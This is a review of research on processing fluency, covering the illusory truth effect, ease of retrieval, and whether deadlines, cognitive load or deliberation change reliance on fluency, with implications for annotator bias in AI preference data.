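# Time pressure, cognitive load and deliberation as moderators of fluency-based judgment

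## Processing fluency and how reliance on it is tested

Processing fluency is the ease a person feels when perceiving, reading, understanding or recalling something. The feeling is about one's own thinking, separate from the information itself. For example, a sentence is easier to read on a crisp page than on a faded photocopy, even though its content is the same. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that this feeling affects judgments that should not depend on it. People tend to judge a statement as truer when it is repeated or otherwise easy to process, which is called the truth effect or illusory truth. They also prefer shapes that are easier to see, and they consider a trait more typical of themselves when they can easily recall examples of it.

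How much people rely on fluency may depend on the conditions in which they make a judgment. Dual-process theories, which contrast quick judgment from a few cues with slower weighing of content, predict that people rely on fluency more when they are rushed, distracted, tired or indifferent.

That prediction matters for preference annotation, in which people compare or rate AI outputs, typically two answers to the same prompt, to produce data for training or evaluation. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers to a prompt to predict which one people would prefer. In a common version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The developer can then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. If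 annotators favour an answer partly because it reads easily, the reward model will also give higher scores to answers that read easily. Typicality bias, a preference for text that a base language model rates as more probable even when it is no more useful, is one proposed form of this problem. However, the psychological evidence comes mostly from laboratory tasks with trivia statements and self-descriptions.

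### Repetition, contrast and recall

To study fluency, an experimenter has to change how easy something feels while changing as little else as possible. The most common way is to repeat a statement, since people process a statement more easily when they have encountered it before. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia up to 27 times and found that rated truth rose most at the second encounter and by smaller and smaller amounts after that.

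Colour contrast changes how easily people can read a statement, even one they have never seen before. They tend to judge statements truer when the letters stand out from the background than when they nearly match it. The third manipulation changes how easily people can recall examples of something. The experimenter asks for a few, which is easy, or for many, which is hard.

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, tested whether these manipulations are interchangeable, as many researchers had assumed for years, by varying repetition and contrast in the same experiment. They repeated the content of statements in paraphrase, so that only the meaning was familiar, and asked some participants to judge truth and others to judge aesthetic appeal. Repetition influenced judgments of truth more than contrast did, while contrast had the stronger influence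 on appeal. An experiment on time pressure that uses contrast to shift truth judgments may therefore start from a small effect, with little room to observe time pressure increasing or reducing it.

### The truth-effect procedure

A truth-effect experiment has two phases. In the exposure phase, participants read plausible statements that few people could confirm or deny, such as "The zipper was invented in Norway." While reading, they usually do a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each statement is. A filler task or a longer delay follows. In the judgment phase, participants see the old statements mixed with new ones and call each true or false, or rate its truth on a scale. The truth effect is the difference between the answers to repeated and new statements. Careful experimenters also rotate the materials, so that a statement that is old for one participant is new for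 another, because otherwise the repeated statements might be more believable to begin with.

In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, for example, participants saw 50 statements one, three, five, seven or nine times each. They saw each statement for four seconds and rated how interesting it was from 1 to 6. A week later they rated the truth of those 50 statements and 50 new ones, again from 1 to 6. The 51 people in the final sample gave the repeated statements an average truth rating of 4.49 and the new ones 3.76.

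Most studies collect judgments soon after exposure. *An overview of TED*, the Truth Effect Database's running analysis of experiments with openly available data, reports that three quarters of the judgment phases took place on the same day as the exposure, after an average gap of just under four minutes. Participants judged about 63 statements on average, and in nearly nine out of ten set-ups exactly half of these were repeated.

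The illusory truth effect varies considerably with the exposure task, and also with the material. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) found an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations when people did an irrelevant task during exposure, but only 0.10 when they judged truth from the start. The average was 0.41 for standard statements and 0.17 for news headlines.

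*The truth about the truth*, a meta-analysis by Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), is the usual reference for the overall size of the effect. It uses two measures. One compares a statement's first rating with its second; the other compares repeated with new statements in the judgment phase, as most experiments on haste and distraction do. Across 51 studies, the effect was about 0.39 standard deviations on the first measure and about 0.5 on the second. Ye and colleagues analyzed 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated an effect of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44) after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. They had to estimate missing statistics for many studies, and under other assumptions the figure ranged from 0.35 to 0.44. The Truth Effect Database has a much higher average, 0.70, but it covers only studies with open data and does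 not correct for the small-study tendency. It is safer to expect an effect near 0.4.

In the database's true/false experiments, repetition multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by 1.79, which would raise the probability of that answer from 50% to about 64%. The spread between individuals is larger than the average effect, and if individual effects follow a normal curve, roughly one person in five shows no effect or a reversed one.

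Relying on fluency can be reasonable. A fact has one correct version and any number of wrong ones, so a claim that someone keeps meeting in the same form has a fair chance of being right. In Hassan and Barber's account, people learn from experience that ease and truth go together. They then use ease as a sign of truth, because they can feel ease but often cannot check truth. The link can be reversed, at least in the laboratory. Vogel and colleagues describe an experiment by Unkelbach in which participants practised on materials where the high-contrast statements were false, and afterwards judged repeated statements as less likely to be true. Fluency misleads when its source is unrelated to truth, as when a sentence is easy to process because an experimenter showed it five minutes earlier.

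### The ease-of-retrieval procedure

Ease of retrieval is how easy it feels to bring examples or arguments to mind, as distinct from what comes to mind. The two are hard to separate because people also tend to recall more when recall is easy. Someone who overestimates how common something is may be relying on the feeling of ease or on the larger number of examples they recalled.

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of retrieval as information*, published as a journal article in 1991, designed a test in which judging by content and judging by ease of recall should produce opposite results. They asked 40 students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or the same number on which they had behaved unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Pretests had shown that most people could manage eight or nine examples comfortably but struggled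 beyond ten. Listing 12 assertive acts rather than 6 should make people feel more assertive if they judge by content, because they have twice the evidence, but less assertive if they judge by ease, because they would expect a truly assertive person to think of examples more easily.

The ratings followed how easily examples came to mind. On a ten-point scale, students who listed assertive acts rated their assertiveness at 6.3 after 6 examples and 5.2 after 12. Students who listed unassertive acts showed the reverse pattern, rating themselves at 5.2 after 6 examples and 6.2 after 12. The pattern fell just short of statistical significance in this small sample but reached it in a second experiment with 158 students. In that experiment, Schwarz and colleagues also checked whether people who have to produce 12 examples resort to weaker ones. Independent raters found the last two examples on the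 long lists at least as extreme as those on the short lists.

In a third experiment, participants listened to meditation music while they recalled examples. Some could attribute the ease or difficulty of recall to the music, and so discount it, because the experimenters had told them that the music helped people recall particular kinds of memories. Their ratings tended to follow the content they recalled, averaging 3.9 after 6 assertive examples and 4.8 after 12. Among participants who could not attribute the feeling to the music, the original pattern held, with ratings of 5.6 after 6 examples and 4.5 after 12.

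The ease-of-retrieval procedure is useful for studying distraction or motivation because a person who switches from relying on ease to relying on content gives the opposite answer. In a truth-effect experiment, a person who stops using fluency only shows a smaller difference between repeated and new statements.

The evidence for the ease-of-retrieval effect is weaker than its fame suggests. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies and found a correlation of .25, or about half a standard deviation, between being asked for few rather than many examples and making the judgment that ease predicts. Correcting for unpublished null results lowered the correlation to between .16 and .19. When studies are weighted strictly by their precision, including a handful of unpublished experiments by Yeager and Krosnick, with several hundred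 people in each condition, lowers it from .24 to .14. Felt ease also accounts for only a third to a half of the effect. Some of the rest may arise because people who must find many examples also think of more counterexamples. A change in the few-versus-many difference under distraction is therefore good evidence of a change in reliance on ease only if the experimenters also measured felt ease.

### What it takes to show moderation

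A moderator is a factor that changes the size or direction of another factor's effect. Moderators are unusually important in this field. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a critical blog post, attributes much of the theory's appeal to researchers' apparent ability to predict when people would rely on ease and when they would rely on other information. Statistically, moderation appears as an interaction, which is a difference between two differences. The invented figures below show the share of statements that people call true.

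| | Repeated statements | New statements | Truth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
| Unhurried | 58% | 50% | 8 points |

Both groups show a truth effect. The interaction is 12 − 8 = 4 percentage points, and only this difference measures whether haste increases reliance on fluency. If rushed people had said "true" ten points more often to both repeated and new statements, haste would have made them more credulous in general without changing the truth effect.

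Testing for moderation requires comparing the groups directly, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without differing reliably between them. This happened in the second experiment by Schwarz and colleagues. They told some participants that other people's experience of the task had matched their own, which should make the feeling of ease or difficulty less informative, and told the rest that it had differed. The ease-of-retrieval pattern was significant in the second group and absent in the first, but the difference between the groups was far from significant. The researchers concluded that the information about other people had had no reliable influence.

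Directly comparing the truth effect in rushed and unrushed participants takes a much larger sample than measuring the average effect. Suppose that half of N participants are rushed and that the truth effect varies from person to person with a standard deviation of s. The average effect in the table is 10 points, and an experiment measures it with a standard error of s/√N. The interaction is only 4 points, and because it compares two groups of N/2, its standard error is 2s/√N, twice as large. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore one fifth as large. Because precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, restoring the original ratio takes 25 times as many people.

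Hassan and Barber calculated that 40 participants would give a 90% chance of detecting a truth effect of 0.53 standard deviations. If the 10-point average corresponds to an effect of that size, a 90% chance of detecting the 4-point interaction requires about 940 participants. The average study in the Truth Effect Database had 218. A study of that size, split evenly into rushed and unhurried groups, would detect the interaction only about one time in three. Even if it found no difference between the groups, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −5 to +5 points, which includes the 4-point interaction.

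Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by testing the same people with and without time pressure, because stable differences in susceptibility to repetition then drop out of the comparison. They also need fewer participants when theory predicts a reversal. If an effect of 10 points in one group became −10 in the other, the interaction would be 20 points, and detecting it would take no more people than detecting a 10-point effect in the whole sample. Ease-of-retrieval experiments can produce such reversals. Researchers studying repetition and time pressure usually look for a modest change in the size of an effect that keeps its direction, so a null result from a few hundred people leaves the question largely open.

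## Why less time, attention or effort might increase reliance on fluency

Psychologists disagree about how people make quick judgments, and therefore about whether hurrying should make them rely more on fluency. The prediction that it should comes from research on persuasion, which examined when people weigh a speaker's arguments and when they just go by who is speaking.

### The heuristic-systematic model

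Chaiken (1980) contrasted two ways a likeable speaker might persuade people. Liking the speaker might affect how well people take in the arguments or how readily they accept them. Or people might skip the arguments and accept the conclusion because they like the speaker. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) describes the first experiment on this idea. Students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or disparaged undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as replacing semesters with trimesters. Students who expected to discuss the same proposal later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likeability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss a different topic were more persuaded when the administrator was likeable, and the number of arguments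 made no difference.

This result became the basis of the heuristic-systematic model. Heuristic processing means judging from one or a few simple cues with little effort, for example by assuming that experts are right. Systematic processing means examining and combining the relevant content, which takes motivation and capacity (time, attention and some knowledge of the subject). According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood, people prefer the mode that takes less effort, but they keep processing until they are as confident as they want to be.

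In a made-up example, suppose that someone wants to be 80% sure before judging whether a statement is true. If its familiarity alone makes them 85% sure, they stop there. If it makes them only 60% sure, the 20-point gap leads them to examine the content, provided they can. The gap widens when an important decision raises the confidence people want, or when conflicting information lowers the confidence they have. Maheswaran and Chaiken (1991) tested the effect of conflicting information. They found that people who considered the task unimportant mostly relied on simple cues, but processed a message systematically when it contradicted what the cues had led them to expect.

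The cues in this research were mostly facts about other people, such as a speaker's expertise or an audience's enthusiasm. Greifeneder and Bless (2007), in *Relying on accessible content versus accessibility experiences*, extended the model to ease of retrieval. They treated the feeling of ease as a single piece of information that summarizes everything a person has just recalled, so using it takes as little effort as using a speaker's credentials. People who rely on ease should therefore answer equally fast whether they have recalled two arguments or five, while people who weigh the arguments should take longer with five.

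Because systematic processing needs both capacity and motivation, lacking either one should be enough to make people rely on ease. An experiment that varies both factors, like the one in the section on memory load, should therefore find that only the group with high capacity and high motivation weighs the content, while the other three groups rely on ease. Distraction should also make no difference to people who were not going to think hard anyway, which is why Greifeneder and Bless instructed all their participants to work attentively before distracting half of them.

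However, systematic processing does not always remove the influence of a cue. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1994 experiment by Chaiken and Maheswaran in which people read about a new answering machine. The description came either from *Consumer Reports*, a credible source, or from a Kmart promotional pamphlet, and its arguments were strong, weak or ambiguous. People with little motivation based their judgments on the source, while motivated people used the arguments when these were clear and conflicted with the source. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced even motivated people, partly by making their thoughts about the machine more positive or more negative.

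The same could happen with the trivia in truth-effect experiments. Someone who thinks hard about whether the zipper came from Norway may come up only with reasons why the familiar claim could be right. The model therefore gives weaker grounds than it first appears to for expecting deliberation to reduce the truth effect, at least for obscure statements.

Motivated people may also keep using a cue that they consider reliable. In another study that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, students learned from a poll that 80% of their peers supported or opposed a new exam policy. Students whom the policy would affect gave more weight to a poll of 1,000 people than to a poll of ten, while the other students treated the two polls alike. If people have learned that ease usually goes with truth, more motivation won't necessarily make them disregard ease.

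The prediction also assumes that using fluency takes almost no effort. *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, which uses a statistical model to separate the sources of the effect, questions this. It proposes that repetition increases fluency automatically, but that people do not interpret and use fluency automatically. Distraction could then interfere with their use of fluency as well as their use of content.

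### Theories in which time matters less

The heuristic-systematic model implies that people can draw on ease of processing faster than on knowledge. *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect* (Unkelbach and Rom, 2017) proposes an account without this difference in speed. In this theory, people judge a statement by what its parts refer to in memory and how coherently those references fit together. Reading "The zipper was invented in Norway" once creates or strengthens a link between zippers and Norway. At the second reading, that link makes the statement seem more coherent and therefore truer.

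Knowledge comes to mind through the same process as the links from the earlier reading. Someone who already associates the zipper with the United States, for example, has links that do not fit the statement. Ease of processing is then a by-product of coherent links rather than the cause of the judgment. Since people do not have to finish one process before starting another, a deadline should not shift the balance between repetition and knowledge. The truth effect should stay the same as long as people still have time to understand the statement.

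The parallel constraint satisfaction model supports a more conditional answer. *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks* (Glöckner and Betsch, 2008) represents a decision as a network of option and cue nodes. Each cue has positive links to the options it supports and negative links to those it counts against, and strong negative links between the options ensure that only one can be chosen. Ease of processing would be one more cue in such a network.

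Each node has an activation between −1 and 1. Its input is the sum of the activations of the nodes connected to it, each multiplied by the strength of its link. When the input is positive, the activation changes at each step as follows:

new activation = 0.95 × current activation + input × (1 − current activation)

If a node's activation is 0.2 and its input is 0.3, its next activation is 0.19 + 0.24 = 0.43. If the input stayed the same, the activation would rise next to 0.58 and settle at about 0.86. When the input is negative, the term in brackets becomes (current activation + 1), and the activation falls towards −1. All nodes change together until the network is stable, and the person chooses the option with the highest activation.

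Links in the network run in both directions, so an option that gains activation also strengthens the cues that support it. Glöckner and Betsch report evidence for this from a task about which of two cities was larger. People changed their ratings of how informative the cues were after merely thinking about how they would decide.

In this model, people combine cues automatically and quickly, even when there are many. When Glöckner and Betsch showed people up to six cues about each pair of cities, most people's choices fitted a weighted combination of all the cues, although the median decision took less than three seconds. Deliberation instead supplies the network with new material, as people look for information, search memory or reinterpret what is already there. People start to deliberate when the network's consistency stays below a threshold. Time limits can lower this threshold, and a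 more important decision can raise it.

A deadline should have little effect when everything relevant is already on the screen or comes to mind at once. It should matter when people have to search for content, because under time pressure they will accept a less consistent picture and stop searching earlier. For example, a time limit might keep someone judging a long answer from opening the source of a doubtful citation, whereas someone judging a single trivia statement has nothing to look up.

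### Accumulating evidence under a deadline

In sequential sampling models, a person accumulates small pieces of evidence for "true" or "false" and answers when the total reaches a threshold. People who must answer quickly can lower the threshold, so they decide sooner but on less evidence.

Whether a lower threshold increases reliance on ease depends on when each kind of evidence arrives. Suppose ease adds 1 unit of evidence per second from the start, while content adds 3 units per second but only begins after one second, when the person has recalled something relevant. After t seconds, where t ≥ 1, ease has contributed t units and content 3(t − 1), so ease's share of the total is t / (4t − 3).

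| Time | Evidence from ease | Evidence from content | Ease's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.5 seconds | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 2 seconds | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| 3 seconds | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| 6 seconds | 6 | 15 | 29% |

With a threshold of 9 units, the person answers after three seconds and ease supplies a third of the evidence. Lowering the threshold to 3 units cuts the time to 1.5 seconds and raises ease's share to half. That share never falls below 25%, however long the person takes, because ease continues to contribute.

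Time matters most when ease and content disagree. If ease favours "true" and content favours "false", the net evidence for "true" is t − 3(t − 1), or 3 − 2t. This is positive until 1.5 seconds and negative afterwards. Someone forced to answer after 1.2 seconds therefore leans towards "true", while someone who takes three seconds leans clearly towards "false".

The example also shows when a deadline should not matter. If the person knows nothing relevant, no content arrives and ease's share is 100% at every moment. If content begins to arrive as early as ease, the share is 25% throughout, as the referential theory predicts. The theories therefore differ mainly over whether content arrives later than ease.

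However, ease can supply a larger share of the evidence without producing a larger truth effect. In the table, ease supplies half the evidence at 1.5 seconds, but this amounts to only 1.5 units, compared with 3 units at three seconds. Whether time pressure increases the difference between repeated and new statements depends on how repetition contributes to the total evidence.

Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, examined this with a diffusion model, a sequential sampling model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary for "true" or one for "false". The model uses people's answers and response times to estimate how fast evidence accumulates, how much of a head start one answer has, and how long people spend on other steps such as reading. In the first experiment, 75 participants judged repeated and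 new statements after ten minutes or a week. Repetition sped up accumulation towards "true", gave "true" a head start and shortened the other steps. All three effects were smaller after a week than after ten minutes.

In the second experiment, Stump and colleagues measured how long 81 participants spent reading a question separately from how long they spent judging a one-word answer to it. When the analysis included only the time spent on the answer, repetition still produced a head start but no longer sped up the accumulation of evidence. The faster accumulation reappeared when the analysis included reading time, which suggests that people begin to gather evidence while still reading. A deadline that starts after the statement has ended may therefore come too late to affect part of the process.

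Haste changes the effects of a head start and of faster accumulation in opposite directions. Let the boundaries lie at a and −a, let v be the speed of accumulation towards "true", and let z be the head start. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 over one unit of time. The probability of a "true" answer is then (1 − e^(−2v(z + a))) / (1 − e^(−4va)), or ½ + z/(2a) when v is zero. The table below uses invented values of v = 0.2 and z = 0.1 for repeated statements. New statements have neither advantage, so their probability of being called true is 50%.

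| Effect of repetition | "True" answers, unhurried (a = 1) | "True" answers, rushed (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Head start only | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Faster accumulation only | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| Both | 64.6% | 64.7% |

With only a head start, rushing doubles the truth effect from 5 to 10 points, because a fixed advantage is a larger share of a shorter distance. With only faster accumulation, rushing halves the effect, because the advantage has less time to build up. With both, the truth effect hardly changes, because the two changes almost cancel at these values. They would not cancel so closely at other values, but the example shows that haste can affect the underlying process even when the truth effect stays the same.

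A deadline could also shrink the difference in ease between new and repeated statements. People in a hurry speed up on everything, but they can save more time on new statements because they already process repeated ones quickly. In the deadline experiments in the next section, the gap in response times between new and repeated statements narrowed under pressure. If the felt difference in ease narrows too, people could rely on ease more and still show no larger truth effect. For example, if a deadline doubles the weight people give to ease but halves the difference they feel, the two changes cancel. Response times alone cannot show whether the felt difference narrows, since people can answer faster without feeling a smaller difference. To separate the felt difference from the weight people give it, experimenters would have to ask participants how easy each statement felt.

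### Ease as a reason to stop thinking

The explanations so far concern how time and effort affect people's reliance on fluency. Fluency may also affect how much effort people make. In the heuristic-systematic model, this would happen whenever fluency makes people confident enough in a judgment to stop thinking about it.

Thompson, Turner and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, asked participants to give their first, intuitive answer to reasoning problems and rate how right it felt (the "feeling of rightness"). Participants could then reconsider. Answers that came to mind faster felt more right, and people spent less time rethinking answers that felt more right and changed them less often. These are correlations, so other differences between problems may contribute to them. Still, they suggest that extra time alone may not reduce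 reliance on ease, because people whose first answer feels right may not use the extra time.

*Speed of Response does not Affect Feelings of Rightness in Reasoning*, a University of Waterloo thesis, distinguishes how quickly an answer comes to mind from how quickly the whole response is made, and finds that response speed has no effect on feelings of rightness. If that is correct, a deadline that only makes people press a key sooner should not make them feel more certain.

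Alter and colleagues argued in 2007 that difficulty might encourage thought, if ease discourages it. They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test in either a normal or a hard-to-read font. The test has three problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students given the normal font solved 1.90 problems on average, and those given the hard-to-read font solved 2.45. Alter and colleagues proposed that the second group mistook difficulty in reading for difficulty in the problems and therefore thought harder.

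Later experiments did not replicate this result. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined the original experiment with 16 replication attempts. The 3,657 people who read a normal font solved 1.43 problems on average, and the 3,710 who read a difficult font solved 1.42. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer to 0.05 more problems solved with the difficult font. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit.

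Meyer and colleagues also traced the original result to one of the three problems. Only 4 of the 20 students in the normal-font group solved it, compared with 16 of 20 in the other group. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half of the normal-font group had also solved it, the difference between the fonts would have been far from significant (p = .36).

One defence of the claim is that difficulty helps only people who can find the right answer once they think harder. Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in two experiments, in which a difficult font improved scores only among participants of high cognitive ability. Meyer and colleagues did not find it in a much larger sample. They identified 2,145 people who could solve all three problems after learning that the tempting answers were wrong. Before this hint, they had solved an average of 2.46 problems in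 the normal font and 2.45 in the difficult one. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, regardless of people's numerical ability.

Difficult fonts slow people down, from about 50 to 53 seconds for the whole test in the pooled data, but it is less clear what people do with the extra time. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency in the monitoring*, a reply to Alter and colleagues, Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013) argued that people spent it thinking, because the delay remained after they had accounted for reading time. Yet their participants rarely used it to change their answers, and Thompson and colleagues suggested that most were justifying what they already believed. Taking longer to respond is therefore weak evidence that someone has examined the content more critically.

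In the same experiments, font difficulty did not affect the feeling of rightness, but how quickly an answer came to mind predicted it. An answer that comes to mind easily may therefore discourage further thought, even though easily readable text does not.

### What each theory predicts

The theories' predictions differ less clearly for cognitive load than for deadlines. Holding digits in mind takes up attention that systematic processing needs, but it could also interfere with the activation of related memories, on which the referential theory depends. The referential theory can therefore explain an effect of load even if deadlines have no effect. The table gives the predicted change in reliance on ease. For the referential theory, which treats ease as only a by-product, it gives the predicted change in the truth effect instead.

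| Theory | Response deadline | Cognitive load | More motivation | More knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic-systematic model | Increase, if people would otherwise weigh useful content | Increase, under the same condition | Decrease, if people have the capacity to think | Decrease, if people also have time and motivation |
| Referential theory | No change | Unclear; load may disrupt links from both repetition and knowledge | No change for a statement judged alone | Decrease where knowledge contradicts the statement, even under a deadline |
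| Parallel constraint satisfaction | No change if all cues are available; increase if people must search | Increase if load disrupts a search | Decrease if more searching finds useful content | Decrease, even under a deadline, if the knowledge comes to mind at once |
| Sequential sampling | Increase if ease arrives before content or gives a head start; decrease if it only speeds accumulation | Increase if load delays content more than ease | The reverse of a deadline, if people raise their threshold | Decrease, as content supplies more of the evidence |

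## Response deadlines and time pressure

Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) tested whether time pressure increases the truth effect, the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer. They expected it to, because people without time to search memory should have little to rely on except how easy a statement feels to process. They found the truth effect in all three of their experiments at the University of Mannheim, which had 317 participants in total, but time pressure did not increase it in any of them.

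### Three experiments with very short deadlines

In the first experiment, 70 people read 80 trivia statements, such as "It takes 14 days for a wombat to digest a meal", and guessed whether a man or a woman had come up with each one. After a five-minute filler task, they judged whether 40 of these statements and 40 new ones were true. Each statement appeared for three seconds before the options "true" and "false" appeared below it. The rushed group then had 650 milliseconds (ms) to press a key, while the other group had no time limit and was told to think carefully. The rushed group called 62.2% of the repeated statements true, and the unhurried group 60.7%. Both figures are far enough below 100% to leave room for an increase.

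The experiment had two weaknesses. The statements were so obscure that the unhurried group may have had nothing to think about, and fast readers could decide during the three seconds before timing began. In the second experiment, with 149 participants, Nadarevic and colleagues therefore played recordings of the statements and made half of them easy, using ones that more than 80% of people in a pretest had classified correctly. The rushed group had 1,000 ms from the end of each recording to answer, and the other group had to wait that long before answering. The rushed group said "true" slightly more often (56% of the time against 52%), but they did so for both repeated and new statements, so time pressure did not reliably change the truth effect.

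A fixed deadline may rush slow people without putting any pressure on quick ones. In the third experiment, 98 participants first judged 20 statements at their own pace. The computer then gave each person in the rushed group a deadline that they had beaten in only a fifth of those judgments, which averaged 783 ms. Everyone read a text about the importance of accuracy and expected feedback on their performance. Participants heard paraphrases of the repeated statements, so that nobody could recognize them from the first word or two. Some other statements contradicted what participants had read earlier, so people who had read that Isaac Newton discovered gravity might now hear that Galileo did. Participants accepted these contradictions no more often than new statements (46% against 48%), which suggests that they listened to the whole statement rather than responding only to a familiar topic.

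| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 70 | 149 | 98 |
| Deadline | 650 ms | 1,000 ms | 783 ms on average |
| "True" answers, repeated and new | 61% and 51% | 57% and 52% | 59% and 48% |
| Average response time, rushed and unhurried | 346 and 2,327 ms | 424 and 1,370 ms | 337 and 2,206 ms |
| Extra time for new statements, rushed | 45 ms | 55 ms | 24 ms |
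| Extra time for new statements, unhurried | 594 ms | 127 ms | 312 ms |
| Bayes factor for no increase | 3.5 | 9.0 | 11.1 |

The unhurried response times in the second experiment exclude the compulsory one-second wait. The deadlines clearly made people answer faster, and participants missed them in only 6% to 10% of trials.

The Bayes factors in the last row compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Across all three experiments, the data were about 16 times more probable if time pressure does not affect the truth effect than if time pressure increases it. That ratio depends on how large an increase the second hypothesis predicts. Nadarevic and colleagues used their software's default setting, which puts half of the weight on group differences larger than about 0.7 standard deviations. The result is therefore strong evidence against a large increase and weaker evidence against a small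 one.

The estimated truth effect was smaller with time pressure (0.45 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.61) than without it (0.54, 0.38 to 0.70), but the difference could easily be due to chance. These figures are also compatible with an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation under pressure.

In the second and third experiments, rushed participants were also as good as unhurried ones at telling true statements from false ones. Nadarevic and colleagues had expected a deadline to keep people from using what they knew. They concluded instead that people can retrieve knowledge quickly and without effort, as the referential theory implies. A defender of the heuristic-systematic model could reply that the experiments never created the condition the model is about, in which people can judge by ease but have no time to consider content. On this reading, the experiments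 show that people can recall simple facts within a second, but not what happens when the relevant content takes longer to retrieve.

### The smaller gap in response times

In every experiment, people took longer to respond to new statements than to repeated ones, and time pressure shrank this gap, from 594 ms to 45 ms in the first experiment. Nadarevic and colleagues suggested that the difference in how easy the statements felt may also have shrunk, which could explain why the truth effect tended to be slightly smaller under pressure.

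People seem to judge ease by comparison. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* cites work by Dechêne and colleagues in which the truth effect appeared reliably only when people judged fluent and disfluent statements together. If time pressure makes all the statements in a list feel similar, it could hide a heavier reliance on ease, and the null result would be weaker evidence against the prediction.

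However, the response times are doubtful evidence that felt ease changed so much. In the first experiment, the gap in response times shrank to a thirteenth of its size, while the truth effect stayed about the same. If felt ease had shrunk in proportion, people would have had to give it about thirteen times as much weight to produce the same effect, which is hard to believe. More likely, people felt most of the ease while reading. Both groups had the same three seconds with each statement before the options appeared, and Stump and colleagues found signs that people start gathering evidence during reading.

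How much the gap shrank also depends on how it is measured. As a share of the time people took over new statements, it fell from 23% without time pressure to 12% with it in the first experiment, and from 13% to 6% in the third. In the second experiment, it rose from 9% to 12%, but that comparison is uncertain because people could make up their minds during the compulsory wait. A smaller difference in felt ease could still explain the null result, but the experiments do not establish that it does.

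Rushing people did not make repetition more persuasive overall. It is less clear how far this result extends, and Nadarevic and colleagues declined to draw real-world conclusions. The participants judged isolated statements with no source, no advice and nothing to look up, so they had little to go on besides repetition and their own knowledge. The deadlines were also a second or less. Nadarevic and colleagues note that much longer deadlines would not have put participants under pressure, because people judge trivia so quickly. Paid comparisons of AI outputs take minutes and involve far more text than one sentence.

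### A longer limit with ease of retrieval

The January 2026 preprint *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* used time limits closer to the time scale of ordinary reading and writing. The researchers picked six news headlines, three real and three fake, that students in a pilot test had rated near the middle of a credibility scale. In the first experiment, 128 participants wrote either two or six reasons why each headline might be true, or the same number of reasons why it might be false. They then rated its credibility from 1 to 9. If people judge credibility by how easily reasons come to mind, a headline should seem more credible after they write two supporting reasons than after they write six, because the sixth reason is hard to find.

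The number of reasons did not reliably affect the ratings, but their direction did. Participants who had argued for the headlines rated them 4.92 on average, compared with 3.65 for those who had argued against them. The researchers acknowledge that participants may simply have guessed that their ratings were supposed to match their arguments.

In the second experiment, all 135 participants wrote supporting reasons, and some had only 20 seconds for each reason. The researchers expected this limit to reveal the effect of ease that had been missing before, but neither the number of reasons, nor the time limit, nor their combination reliably affected credibility.

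This is weak evidence about time pressure, mainly because of how the experiments were designed. The time limit applied only to writing the reasons, and participants could take as long as they liked to rate the headlines. The limit also increased with the number of reasons, from 40 seconds for two to two minutes for six. In the first experiment, both groups found the task hard, with a median difficulty of 6.83 out of 9 for two reasons and 8.00 for six. In the second, the limit did not widen the difference in difficulty, which was 1.33 points without the limit and 1.00 with it.

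The estimate is imprecise. The interaction between the number of reasons and the time limit was 0.24 points on the nine-point scale, with a standard error of 0.42 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to +1.1. The experiment could easily have missed a change of half a point. A better test would use a task in which ease clearly affects judgments, and would limit the time allowed for the judgment itself.

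### Deadlines that do favour simple cues

Time limits can make people rely more on simple cues. People who have heard of only one of two cities often infer that it is larger. They use the recognition heuristic if they do so without considering anything else they know about the city. In *A matter of time*, Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl (2012) gave some participants two seconds for each comparison. According to a summary by Nadarevic and colleagues, these participants used the heuristic more often than people with no time limit, and used further knowledge less.

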